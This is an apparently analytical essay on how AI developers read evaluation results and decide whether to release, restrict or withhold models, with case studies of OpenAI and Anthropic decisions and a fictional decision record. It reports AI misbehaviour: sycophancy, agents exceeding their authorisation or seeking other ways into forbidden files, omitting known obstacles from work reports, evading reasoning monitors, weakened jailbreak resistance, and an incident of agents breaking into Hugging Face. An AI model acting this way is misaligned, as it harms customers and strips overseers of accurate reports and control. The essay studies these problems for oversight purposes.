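Developers seemed willing to cite a benchmark despite its known faults. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in developers' announcements that year came after this report. Developers may have had no better test of expert knowledge, but such a fault would have been an obvious reason to discount a bad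 score.

Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks to tell a story of progress as much as to measure it. That seems true of announcements, but the percentages alone don't show that developers hid bad scores. Some models are built for images and others for code, so developers have good reasons to use different tests. More than a quarter of the benchmarks were also published during 2025, which left less time for other developers to adopt them. To measure how much developers favoured good results, researchers would need the scores they left out.

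A little selection could mislead a reader. If a developer compares its model with an equally good one on 20 benchmarks, its model will come out ahead on about ten by chance. The developer could then report only those ten in an announcement without including any incorrect numbers.

#### Choosing the comparison

Developers can also choose how to run a test and which rival models to include. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, July 2024) describes several examples. When Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus, it compared the model with GPT-4's scores from March 2023, although OpenAI had since released better versions. GPT-4 Turbo, one of these, beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which Chan could find scores for both models.

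OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o gave it a score of 88.7% on MMLU. OpenAI let GPT-4o reason step by step, but the scores it showed for other models came from tests without step-by-step reasoning. Under the same conditions as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, only slightly more than Claude 3 Opus at 86.8%. OpenAI disclosed GPT-4o's method in a caption but did not make clear that the other models were tested differently.

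Chan's most serious example is OpenAI's test of whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological weapon. OpenAI divided the task into five stages. Experts with access to GPT-4 did better at all five, and students did better at three. Chan writes that the combined improvement was statistically significant, at least for people with some expertise. OpenAI instead treated the stages as five separate tests, applied a correction for multiple comparisons and reported no significant effect. That correction is standard for unrelated questions, but an attacker has to complete every stage, so Chan has the better argument about which analysis fits the risk.

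He still warns against assuming that exaggerated claims are deliberate. Companies update their models without much notice, and a competitor may not know which version to test or may not have access to it.

Thezvi complained that Google switched baselines so that Gemini 4 Argon always won. This practice is harder to excuse, because both older models were Google's own. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as two older ones, and chance decides their order on each metric. The new model beats a fixed baseline half the time, but it beats at least one of the two baselines two thirds of the time, because it comes last one time in three. Over 12 metrics, choosing the more favorable baseline for each metric raises the expected number of wins from six to eight.

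Winning on all 12 metrics just by switching baselines would have a probability of less than 1% if the metrics were independent, so the switching alone is unlikely to explain the wins. thezvi accepts that Argon is much stronger than Gemini 3.8 Flash in nearly every way. But the switching makes it hard to tell how large the improvement was, and whether Argon got worse than one of the older models on a particular behaviour.

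#### What selective reporting shows about internal judgement

A developer that publishes a flattering announcement hasn't necessarily fooled itself, because the people who write announcements are trying to sell a model and may know what they left out. None of the 231 benchmarks in the 2025 announcements addressed bias, potential harms or safety, but developers routinely cover these subjects in system cards. In the 217-page report with the disputed comparisons, Google also acknowledged that it couldn't rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching several danger thresholds. It probably wouldn't have published that if it had looked only for good news.

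Publishing both passes and failures doesn't prove that a team weighed them fairly either. A team could publish all ten results from the earlier example and still believe the model had a 91% chance of being acceptable, because it had privately discounted every failure. Selective reporting is more worrying if the executives who decide on the release see the same selection. They would then be like the reader who saw only five passes, even if the test team had judged all ten results fairly.

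Baack and colleagues, Chan and thezvi all worked from published material, so none of them measured how evaluators judge results inside a company. A direct test could borrow the design of the death-penalty experiment. Researchers would give evaluators identical descriptions of a test, tell half of them that their company's model had passed and the other half that it had failed, and ask everyone to rate the method. They would also need to ask evaluators, before and after giving them the result, how likely they thought the model was to be acceptable, because an evaluator with good reason to trust a model should be somewhat suspicious of a test it fails. The researchers could repeat the experiment with outside evaluators who had seen the same earlier evidence. If employees discounted the failure much more than the outsiders did, their stake in the launch would be a likely reason.

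## Deciding to release, restrict or withhold a model

Even a team that reads its results without confirmation bias will usually have some doubt left about a model. The developer must still decide whether to release the model, release it with extra safeguards or to fewer people, retrain and retest it, or withhold it. Any of these choices can be a mistake, but some mistakes are much worse than others.

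### What each choice costs if the reading was wrong

Once released, a faulty model harms people until someone notices and the developer withdraws it. The developer can withdraw it within days if the model runs only on its own servers, but can't do so once it has published the model's weights.

Limiting access to a model reduces the harm it can do, but also the benefit. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, some cybersecurity customers got it first and other paying customers later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Users on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan did not get it. A developer can also give different customers different versions of one model. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI said its published results came from a version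 with special access, not the one most customers use.

Restricting a safe model keeps a useful tool from honest people. Whether restrictions help with an unsafe model depends on the fault. Vetting customers, for example, protects well against criminals but does little to stop a model from exceeding its permissions while working for an honest customer.

Retraining takes time and computing power, which the developer wastes if the model was fine. It can also hide a fault, because the model may learn to pass the test without learning to behave well elsewhere. The team also can't assume that its other results still hold, since training that fixes one behaviour can worsen another.

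Withholding a model carries its own risk, because customers keep using the old one, including its faults. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from real use and from red-teaming. If OpenAI had withheld Astra over an unrelated doubt, its customers would have kept using a model that handled these requests less safely. Staff may also keep using a withheld model, which is one reason OpenAI reviews internal deployment separately.

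### Comparing expected losses

A team can compare the four options by estimating how much each would cost if the model is sound and if it has a serious fault. With $p$ as the chance of a serious fault,

$$\text{expected loss} = (1-p) \times L_{sound} + p \times L_{faulty}$$

The losses below are invented. Each measures how much worse an option is than the best choice, which is to release a sound model or withhold a faulty one.

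| Option | Loss if the model is sound | Loss if it has a serious fault |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 100 |
| Release with limited access | 4 | 35 |
| Retrain and retest | 8 | 12 |
| Withhold | 25 | 0 |

Retraining a faulty model still has a loss of 12 because it takes work and the fault might remain after the second round of tests. The best option then depends on $p$.

| Chance of a serious fault | Release | Limited access | Retrain | Withhold | Best option |
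|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0 | 4.6 | 8.1 | 24.5 | Release |
| 10% | 10.0 | 7.1 | 8.4 | 22.5 | Limited access |
| 30% | 30.0 | 13.3 | 9.2 | 17.5 | Retrain |
| 70% | 70.0 | 25.7 | 10.8 | 7.5 | Withhold |

With these losses, an unrestricted release is the best option only if the chance of a serious fault is below about 6%. A team can therefore be right that a model is probably fine and still have good reason not to release it to everyone.

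The decision also depends on how quickly the developer could undo a mistake. If a fast rollback cut every loss in the "serious fault" column to a tenth, releasing the model would be the best option even at a 30% chance of a fault. That reasoning might suit an irritating change of tone, but not a model that could help someone build a weapon, because people would still have the instructions after the model was withdrawn.

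Nobody can estimate such losses precisely, and people can easily adjust rough estimates until they favour a launch. Comparing the losses is still useful because it separates disagreement about how likely a fault is from disagreement about how much harm it would do. Two people who both put the chance of a fault at 10% may disagree about the release only because one thinks a fault would do much less harm, and more testing of the model's failure rate won't settle that.

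### Three OpenAI decisions

OpenAI has had to make this choice with at least three models whose results pointed in different directions.

| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What looked good | Offline tests and a small user trial | Persistence with tasks | Professional and scientific work, at a lower cost |
| What looked bad | Some expert testers felt that something was off | Staying within its authorisation and reporting on its work | Reporting obstacles and resisting jailbreaks |
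| What prevailed | The user trial | The behaviour problems | The gains, with adjustments for the regressions |
| What followed | A rollback within days | No release | A release with tighter access |

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually open account of the company's mistake with an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

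The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, the results of offline tests, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new model with those of other users. Those given the new model seemed to like it. The tests that could block the release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the deployment tests measured it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but several were more concerned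 about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy.

OpenAI then considered whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's subjective impressions. It decided to launch the update, citing users' positive reactions.

Users' positive reactions in the A/B test were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings and measured such ratings, among other things, in the test, so an update that had learned to flatter people would do well on both. Suppose there was a 10% chance before the test that the update had a serious flattery problem. If 90% of updates with the problem and 90% of those without it would please users, a successful test leaves the chance at 10%.

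The testers' unease could have moved the estimate much further. If they feel uneasy about 60% of updates with a serious problem and 20% of the others, their unease triples the odds of a serious problem and raises its probability to 25%. With the invented losses above, retraining would then be a better option than limited access. However, OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they were uneasy about every new version, their unease should not have changed the estimate.

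The testers' remarks were too vague to act on, but OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a few days to find out what prompted them, for example by comparing how the old and new models answered users who wanted approval for a bad idea.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI clearly saw that the model was misbehaving, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to fully restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

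OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and said it should have paid closer attention to the testers. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

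These changes are sensible, but OpenAI's promise about blocking launches leaves out the hardest part, which is how many testers have to be uneasy, and how uneasy, before it holds a model back. Some threshold is necessary, because a company that blocked every launch over a vague complaint would release very little.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, in late September 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because of a behaviour problem, although the model was reportedly better at persisting with tasks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

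Greater persistence may have contributed to the problem. Suppose an agent needs a file that it has no permission to open. A model that gives up easily will stop and report that it can't open the file, which lowers its score on a test of task completion. A more persistent model may look for another way in. If it finds one, its score goes up, but so does the risk to the customer. If that happened here, OpenAI couldn't count the persistence as a benefit that offsets the overstepping.

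Limiting access would have been a poor solution because this kind of fault doesn't require a malicious user. A vetted company could give the model an ordinary job, and the model could still go into systems it was supposed to leave alone. Inaccurate reports make this worse, since the company would learn about it late or never.

OpenAI didn't withhold the whole generation. On 26 October it published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra, with sections on whether Terra respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. GPT-6.1 Sol was also on sale by November. Releasing them was reasonable if they did better on the behaviour that kept Astra from release, because models with the same version number don't necessarily have the same faults.

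### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The good results in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mostly concern the quality and cost of work. GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, and by 9 points on a test of scientific work at the command line. It cost less than a third as much to run on both tests. OpenAI also cut the model's basic API price by 20%.

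The bad results concerned honesty and misuse. thezvi quotes the safety overview, in which OpenAI reported that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when reporting on its work. It had also become less resistant to jailbreaks, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", where a blocker is something that prevents a model from finishing a task.

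"More likely" could describe a rise in the share of reports that are misleading from 1% to 2%, or from 10% to 30%, and the two would call for very different decisions. Even a small rise could matter for a cheaper model. If customers give it twice as many tasks because the price has fallen, the number of misleading reports will double even if the rate stays the same.

OpenAI responded to the jailbreak results by adjusting which high-risk requests the model refuses. thezvi describes the regression as only partly mitigated, but credits the company for reporting it plainly. OpenAI also tightened access to the more permissive versions of the model. At launch, it planned to offer the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests only to a smaller group that it had approved separately.

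Stricter refusals can also block legitimate requests. GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that a version of GPT-6.2 for everyday conversation, released about a week later, resisted jailbreaks better but refused slightly more legitimate requests in a test with difficult prompts. This was a different version from Astra, so the result doesn't show how many harmless requests Astra's new limits block.

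The adjustments fit the jailbreak problem much better than the reporting problem. A model that refuses dangerous requests more often will still leave obstacles out of its report on a harmless one. OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, which might catch some omissions, but according to the same card, the model had become better at evading one kind of monitoring. thezvi notes that monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they had access to both the model's reasoning and its actions. An omission from a report is much less conspicuous than such an attempt.

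This release is hard to reconcile fully with the decision in September. One of OpenAI's two stated reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was how it told users about its work, yet two months later the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was worse than GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. But GPT-6.2 Astra may have been much better than GPT-6.1 Astra while still slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra, or GPT-6.1 Astra's overstepping may have been the decisive problem in September. Bloomberg also reports that OpenAI scrapped the earlier release to establish stronger safeguards, so the company may have been willing to accept more risk from the model once those were ready.

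The release doesn't clearly break the promises OpenAI made in May 2025 either. The company had said it would consider deception as a reason to block a launch, but it hadn't said that every regression would block one. It also kept its promise to disclose known limitations.

### What nobody sees after a model is withheld

These decisions are hard to judge by their results because a developer sees results only for the models it releases. Nobody knows whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have caused a serious incident or worked for months without trouble if it had been released. Courts have the same difficulty with bail, because nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have committed a crime if released.

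If OpenAI had listened to its testers and held back the GPT-4o update, there would have been no public complaints or rollback to show that the testers were right. Staff might now remember it as a promising update that users had liked and that a few colleagues stopped because of a feeling.

Withholding models makes it hard to find out how reliable warnings about them are. Suppose expert testers object to 20 models over several years. The developer withholds the 15 that worry them most and releases the other five, one of which turns out to have a serious fault. The testers were right about one in five of the released models, but that is little evidence about the withheld ones. Overall, they were right 80% of the time if all 15 withheld models were faulty and 5% of the time if none were, and the developer's records can't show where in that range the true figure lies.

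The record of a later release such as GPT-6.2 Astra can't show what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done, because the later release is a different model with different safeguards. A developer can learn a little more by running a withheld model on copies of real tasks in a closed environment and having people inspect the results. That could reveal how often the model oversteps, but not how customers would have reacted or what attackers would have discovered.

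Developers also have incomplete evidence about the outcomes of models they do release. The flattery in GPT-4o was easy to notice because it appeared in ordinary conversations, and OpenAI recognised it within a few days. When an agent omits an obstacle from its report, the customer may not find out for months that part of the work is missing, and may then blame something else. A few weeks without reported problems after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore be much weaker evidence of success than it would have been for the GPT-4o update.

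### Commercial pressure and the stated reasons

OpenAI had commercial reasons to release GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI launched the model days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 eight days earlier, and OpenAI repeatedly compared the new Astra with it in the launch announcement.

That timing is weak evidence about why OpenAI accepted the regressions. A company that considered its model safe enough would also want to launch it before a rival's big week. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure in September, when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, so pressure alone can't explain both decisions.

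The September decision also doesn't prove that OpenAI put safety first. A business that gives an agent access to its files doesn't want one that exceeds its permissions and misreports what it did, so a company that cared only about sales might also have held the model back. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Earlier in September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company must be willing to slow down or withhold further scaling when it isn't confident enough about safety, The Straits Times reported. He was talking about building more capable models, not about a particular release, but launching a model with known control problems a few weeks later would have been awkward.

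There is some evidence of haste at OpenAI around the time of the GPT-4o update. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* mentions a Financial Times report from the same month that employees were worried about the speed of releases and lacked the time to finish tests properly. The article doesn't connect those worries to this update, though, and OpenAI had considered the change so subtle that it didn't plan to announce it, which makes a rush for publicity less likely. OpenAI's own explanation, that it trusted users' reactions too much, is enough to account for the mistake. That explanation is also partly commercial, since a company that sells a chatbot has good reason to care whether people like it.

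Commercial pressure can change a decision even if everyone reads the test results fairly and gives their real reasons. The developer bears most of the losses from a delay, but other people suffer much of the harm from a faulty model. In the invented example, an unrestricted release was the best option only when the chance of a serious fault was below about 6%. If the developer bears a fifth of the losses from a faulty model and ignores the rest, it will prefer an unrestricted release until the chance reaches about 24%. At a 10% chance, such a developer could truthfully say that it had considered the risk and still release the model to everyone.

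Outsiders could judge OpenAI's reasons better if they had the results of GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same test of honest reporting, and the pass mark OpenAI was using in September. A large improvement would support the company's account. If the two models scored about the same, something other than the model's honesty must have changed in those two months, possibly the new safeguards or the funding round.

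## Procedures that guard against one-sided readings

People who want to launch a model can make some evaluation decisions before they know which answer would help the launch. This helps guard against bias from their preference, which they can't get rid of by trying to be fair.

### Planning the analysis before testing

Preregistration means recording a dated plan before seeing the data. Researchers state their question, how they will collect and analyse the data, and which results would support their hypothesis. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results.

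In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. They found that 96% of the ordinary papers reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports.

That gap is far too large to be chance, but preregistration is probably not its only cause. Journals usually prefer positive results, and registered reports remove both that preference and the researchers' freedom to adjust the analysis. Many of the registered reports also repeated earlier studies, and researchers may choose the format for claims they already doubt. A company that keeps its plan in private files gets only part of the benefit, because outsiders won't notice if a result never appears.

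Besides the pass marks and margins, the plan should cover small choices that people would otherwise make while looking at the scores, such as how to handle crashed runs or which older models to include in a trend. These choices can change the verdict. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated the speed-up at Anthropic at 1.9, but other analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Someone choosing among those analyses after seeing the results could have put Anthropic on either side of its threshold of 2.

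The team should also write down what each result would mean, by estimating how often a sound model and a faulty one would fail each test. Anyone who later wants to play down a failure has to explain which estimate was wrong.

Even a precise plan may come too late, because developers test many versions of a model during training and the evaluation team has often already seen rough scores. The team should list what it already knows about the results. Plans can also fail when a model behaves unexpectedly. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated too often for METR's standard scoring rule. METR published the result under that rule alongside two alternatives, which is a good way to depart from a plan openly.

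### Hiding the results while choosing the analysis

No plan covers every faulty item or strange transcript. In a blind analysis, the people who handle these don't know how their decisions affect the result until they have finished. MacCoun and Perlmutter recommended this method, already used in physics, to other sciences in *Blind analysis* (2015). They wrote that physicists had noticed new estimates of physical constants were closer to the published values than the measurement errors would suggest, apparently because researchers looked harder for mistakes when a number seemed wrong.

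One method is to hide the real score difference from the analysts until their rules are final. Suppose a new model scores 4 points below the old one. A colleague secretly adds 6 points to the difference, so the analysts see the new model 2 points ahead. They decide which runs and items to remove and write down the final rules. The colleague subtracts the 6 points only after they have done this.

Adding a secret number to the displayed score difference hides which model is ahead, but analysts can still see whether a correction helps the new one. If removing some runs changes the difference from 2 to 3 points, they know the new model has gained a point. The colleague who adds the number should therefore also replace the models' names with random labels and sometimes reverse the sign of the difference, so the analysts can't tell which model gained.

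It is harder to hide which model is which when reviewers read transcripts, because a transcript may include the model's name or reviewers may recognise its style. The team should therefore ask reviewers at the end to guess which model was which. If they guess right much more often than chance, the blinding failed. Someone outside the analysis also has to watch the unblinded runs for emergencies, such as an agent that has left its test environment.

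Blinding can also hide mistakes in a test's setup, because people often discover them by noticing an implausible score. The team can still fix such a mistake after the reveal if it reports both the original and corrected scores.

The history of physical constants is good evidence of the problem but weaker evidence that blinding fixes it, because it doesn't compare blinded teams with unblinded ones. Still, someone who doesn't know which model a correction favours can't deliberately favour one, and blinding scores takes very little effort.

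### Considering the opposite result

In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston tested a simple remedy for cases where everyone already knows the scores, using the death-penalty experiment from 1979. They asked some students to be as fair and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror, and others to consider at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

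Asking people to consider the opposite reduced the bias more than asking them to be fair. A second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, had a similar outcome using materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. A general appeal to be objective probably does little because people already think they are, whereas the question about the opposite result gives them something specific to check.

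A team can apply this to each objection in turn:

1. Write down the objection, such as "this run failed because the server was slow".
2. Ask whether anyone would have raised it if the model had passed.
3. Look for the same fault among the passes and in the old model's results.
4. Apply the same correction wherever the fault appears.

The third step matters because a person can sincerely answer "yes, I would have objected anyway" and be wrong. The question may also work less well on a release team than it did on students. An answer of "no" doesn't always mean bias, since someone with good evidence that a model is acceptable has some reason to suspect a test that the model fails.

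### Building a safety case

When the team has to defend its conclusion, it can present the argument as a safety case. The team starts with a claim, such as "this model will not leak customers' files in ordinary use", divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. It then lists the defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong.

Suppose the evidence is that the model leaked nothing in 3,000 trials. *Eliminative Argumentation* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2015) distinguishes three kinds of defeater, which would apply here.

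| What the defeater attacks | Example | How the team could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence | The grader missed some leaks | Have people read a sample of the trials it passed |
| The step from evidence to claim | The model recognised the trials as tests | Compare its behaviour with records of real use |
| The claim | An employee has seen a leak | Investigate, and change the claim if the report is true |

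Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objected in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe by working out how it could cause an accident. She also found little evidence that safety cases make systems safer.

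The best-known example on her side is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had already prepared a safety case for the fleet, but it missed the danger. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and had not made this clear to its customer.

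Haddon-Cave still saw a use for safety cases, but he wanted them to be shorter and to concentrate on the risks, and he suggested calling them "risk cases". A developer that has released several models without a disaster should be especially wary of the Nimrod team's assumption, because its next model may have skills that the earlier ones lacked.

Eliminative argumentation partly answers Leveson's criticism. It measures confidence in a claim by how many of the identified doubts, called defeaters, the team has resolved. A claim with three of its five defeaters resolved scores 3 out of 5. Teams raise the score by resolving defeaters rather than by adding favourable tests, and the unresolved defeaters stay visible.

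But a team can raise the score by listing defeaters that are easy to resolve. Resolving nine out of ten looks excellent, even if the remaining one is that the model recognised every test. The score also leaves out defeaters that nobody thought of. Someone with no stake in the launch should therefore write the list, and readers should look at the unresolved defeaters before the total. Leveson's objection is much weaker with these precautions, because part of the team's job is then to show that the model is unsafe.

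A safety case for continuing a training run, of the kind OpenAI proposed in September 2026, is harder to write than one for a finished model. The developer has to predict what more training will do, using evidence from earlier models or from earlier in the same run. An important defeater is that the next stage may produce a skill or habit that the previous one didn't. Stopping a run is also expensive, so the developer will want the case to succeed.

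### Arguing from changes since the last model

Writing a full argument about misalignment risk for every model takes a lot of work, so Anthropic describes how each new model changes its existing argument, as it did for Claude Mythos 5.2. Of the eight numbered claims that thezvi discusses, Anthropic treated five as unchanged and three as affected by the model's improved capabilities, including its greater skill at acting covertly.

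thezvi likes the format and thinks that frequent releases more or less require it. His worry that Anthropic will keep dismissing small changes is easy to put into numbers.

Suppose the original case has a 2% chance of being wrong, and each new model multiplies the odds of that by 1.3. After one release the chance is about 2.6%, and hardly anyone would withhold a model over the difference. After ten releases it is about 22%. Anthropic released at least five models between July and November 2026, so ten releases might not take long.

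A team can keep the shorter format if it also compares each model with the one in the last full case. It should set a limit in advance on the total change, and write a new case when the change reaches that limit or after a fixed period, whichever comes first. People who didn't write the old case should review the new one, since the original writers may copy their old answers.

Anthropic's periodic risk reports could serve as full reviews. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was pleased by how much alarming information the August report revealed, but only assuming Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers of a company's own report can't check that assumption.

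### Getting an outside review

An outside reviewer with enough access can check a team's interpretation of its results. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published their assessment of the risk from misaligned models, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, with an internal review and a review by METR. Anthropic had given METR an unredacted copy of the report, a draft of the internal review, written answers and interviews with key employees.

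Reviewers can also get a report changed. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the content of the second. Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about it. METR also assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them.

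A company can withhold important evidence from a report without redacting anything. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in its February report on automated research, although much of the report's evidence was unpublished. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

Attempts to break safeguards provide some of the clearest evidence that outside reviewers are useful. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with someone from Redwood Research, also found new ones, according to METR's list of its work. A vulnerability is more convincing than an opinion because the developer can reproduce it.

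#### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to assess research speed. Bot Mutiny estimates that this took about two and a half full-time people and about fifteen interviews. METR could examine training compute, headcount, AI use and benchmark results, including results for unreleased Anthropic models.

METR took no payment. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR is funded by donations, although AI companies give it access and free tokens (the units of text that companies charge for). Depending on developers for access could make it reluctant to offend them. But its findings weren't especially flattering to Anthropic, since it concluded that the company's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration.

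#### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

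Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions in a statement printed by ETV Bharat. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His safety argument is plausible, but Anthropic's commercial interest also favored redaction, so readers can't tell from the decision which reason mattered more.

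Readers can check some of METR's conclusions more easily than others. They can compare its estimate of overall speed with the figures Anthropic later published in its system card, but they can do much less to check its view of what might slow progress. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that it wasn't confident about this and that its understanding had changed several times during the work. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks, so outsiders can't examine METR's reasons or look for an obstacle it missed.

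METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so its honesty alone would not show that its interpretation is right. A second group with the same access could interpret the evidence separately and publish only its conclusion, without revealing any more of Anthropic's secrets. ISED similarly recommends showing sensitive details to trusted bodies, such as governments, when they can't be made public.

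METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A reader should look for such a statement before deciding how much weight to give a review.

#### Newer terms and slow reviews

Anthropic announced broader terms on 15 October. Six METR employees got office space, company computers and access much like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic can redact limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* adds that evaluators can't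 own shares in the developer or receive funding from it.

These terms are much better than a right to redact anything non-public. Their value will depend on how broadly Anthropic interprets "architecture", because a detail that explains faster progress might also count as architecture.

Reviews can also arrive too late to affect a decision. METR's review of the August report concerned models from 15 July but appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks later. For a release decision, reviewers may have to accept a less thorough check. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered before GPT-5's release. The answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. Such a checklist is quick, but it works only if the developer knows the answers and gives them honestly.

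### A one-page decision record

A short record lets a reviewer see what the team decided before and after it saw the results. ISED asks evaluators to report their purpose and methods, the exact system they tested, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. A release record also needs the decision, the objections to it and what would change it.

The example below is for Heron 3, a fictional coding agent that would replace Heron 2. Before testing, the team fills in the first table and the pass marks in the second.

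| Plan | Entry for 2 March |
|---|---|
| Decision to make | Whether to offer Heron 3 to business customers |
| System under test | Release candidate 4 with its normal tools; safeguards off for the biology test only |
| Known already | An earlier version sometimes exceeded its permissions |
| Sample | 200 biology tasks; 2,000 harmful requests per model; 600 permission scenarios; 1,000 work reports per model |
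| Conflict of interest | The test lead owns company shares, so someone from another department holds the key to the model labels |

| Test | Pass mark for the whole 95% interval | Result and 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology (blocking) | Score below 40% | 22% (17% to 28%) | Pass |
| Refusing harmful code (blocking) | No more than 3 points worse than Heron 2 | 1.0 point better (0.8 worse to 2.8 better) | Pass |
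| Staying within permissions (blocking) | Violations in under 1% of runs | 2.0% (1.1% to 3.5%) | Fail |
| Honest work reports (tracked) | Misleading reports up by less than 2 points | Up 2.0 points (0.3 to 3.7) | Disputed |

| Decision | Entry for 20 March |
|---|---|
| The dispute | The grader flagged 50 reports by Heron 3 and 30 by Heron 2. Blinded reviewers disagree about 20 of the 50 and 5 of the 30. Without those, the rise is 0.5 points (−0.9 to 1.9), which would pass. |
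| Opposite result | An engineer called the permission scenarios unrealistic, but nobody said so when Heron 2 passed them. The team will check them for both models, and the failure stands meanwhile. |
| Open defeaters | Heron 3 may have recognised the refusal test. The grader may have missed misleading reports, since nobody has read the unflagged ones. |
| Verdict | Do not release. Retrain Heron 3 on permissions, then repeat all four tests with new items. |
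| Dissent | The product lead would release it now to customers who turn off file access. |
| What would change the verdict | A pass on 3,000 new permission scenarios, with no failure on the other blocking tests |
| Outside review | An evaluator gets this record and all transcripts by 27 March. The company may redact only customer data, and the evaluator may say what is missing. |
| Next full safety case | Before Heron 4 or by 1 September, whichever comes first |
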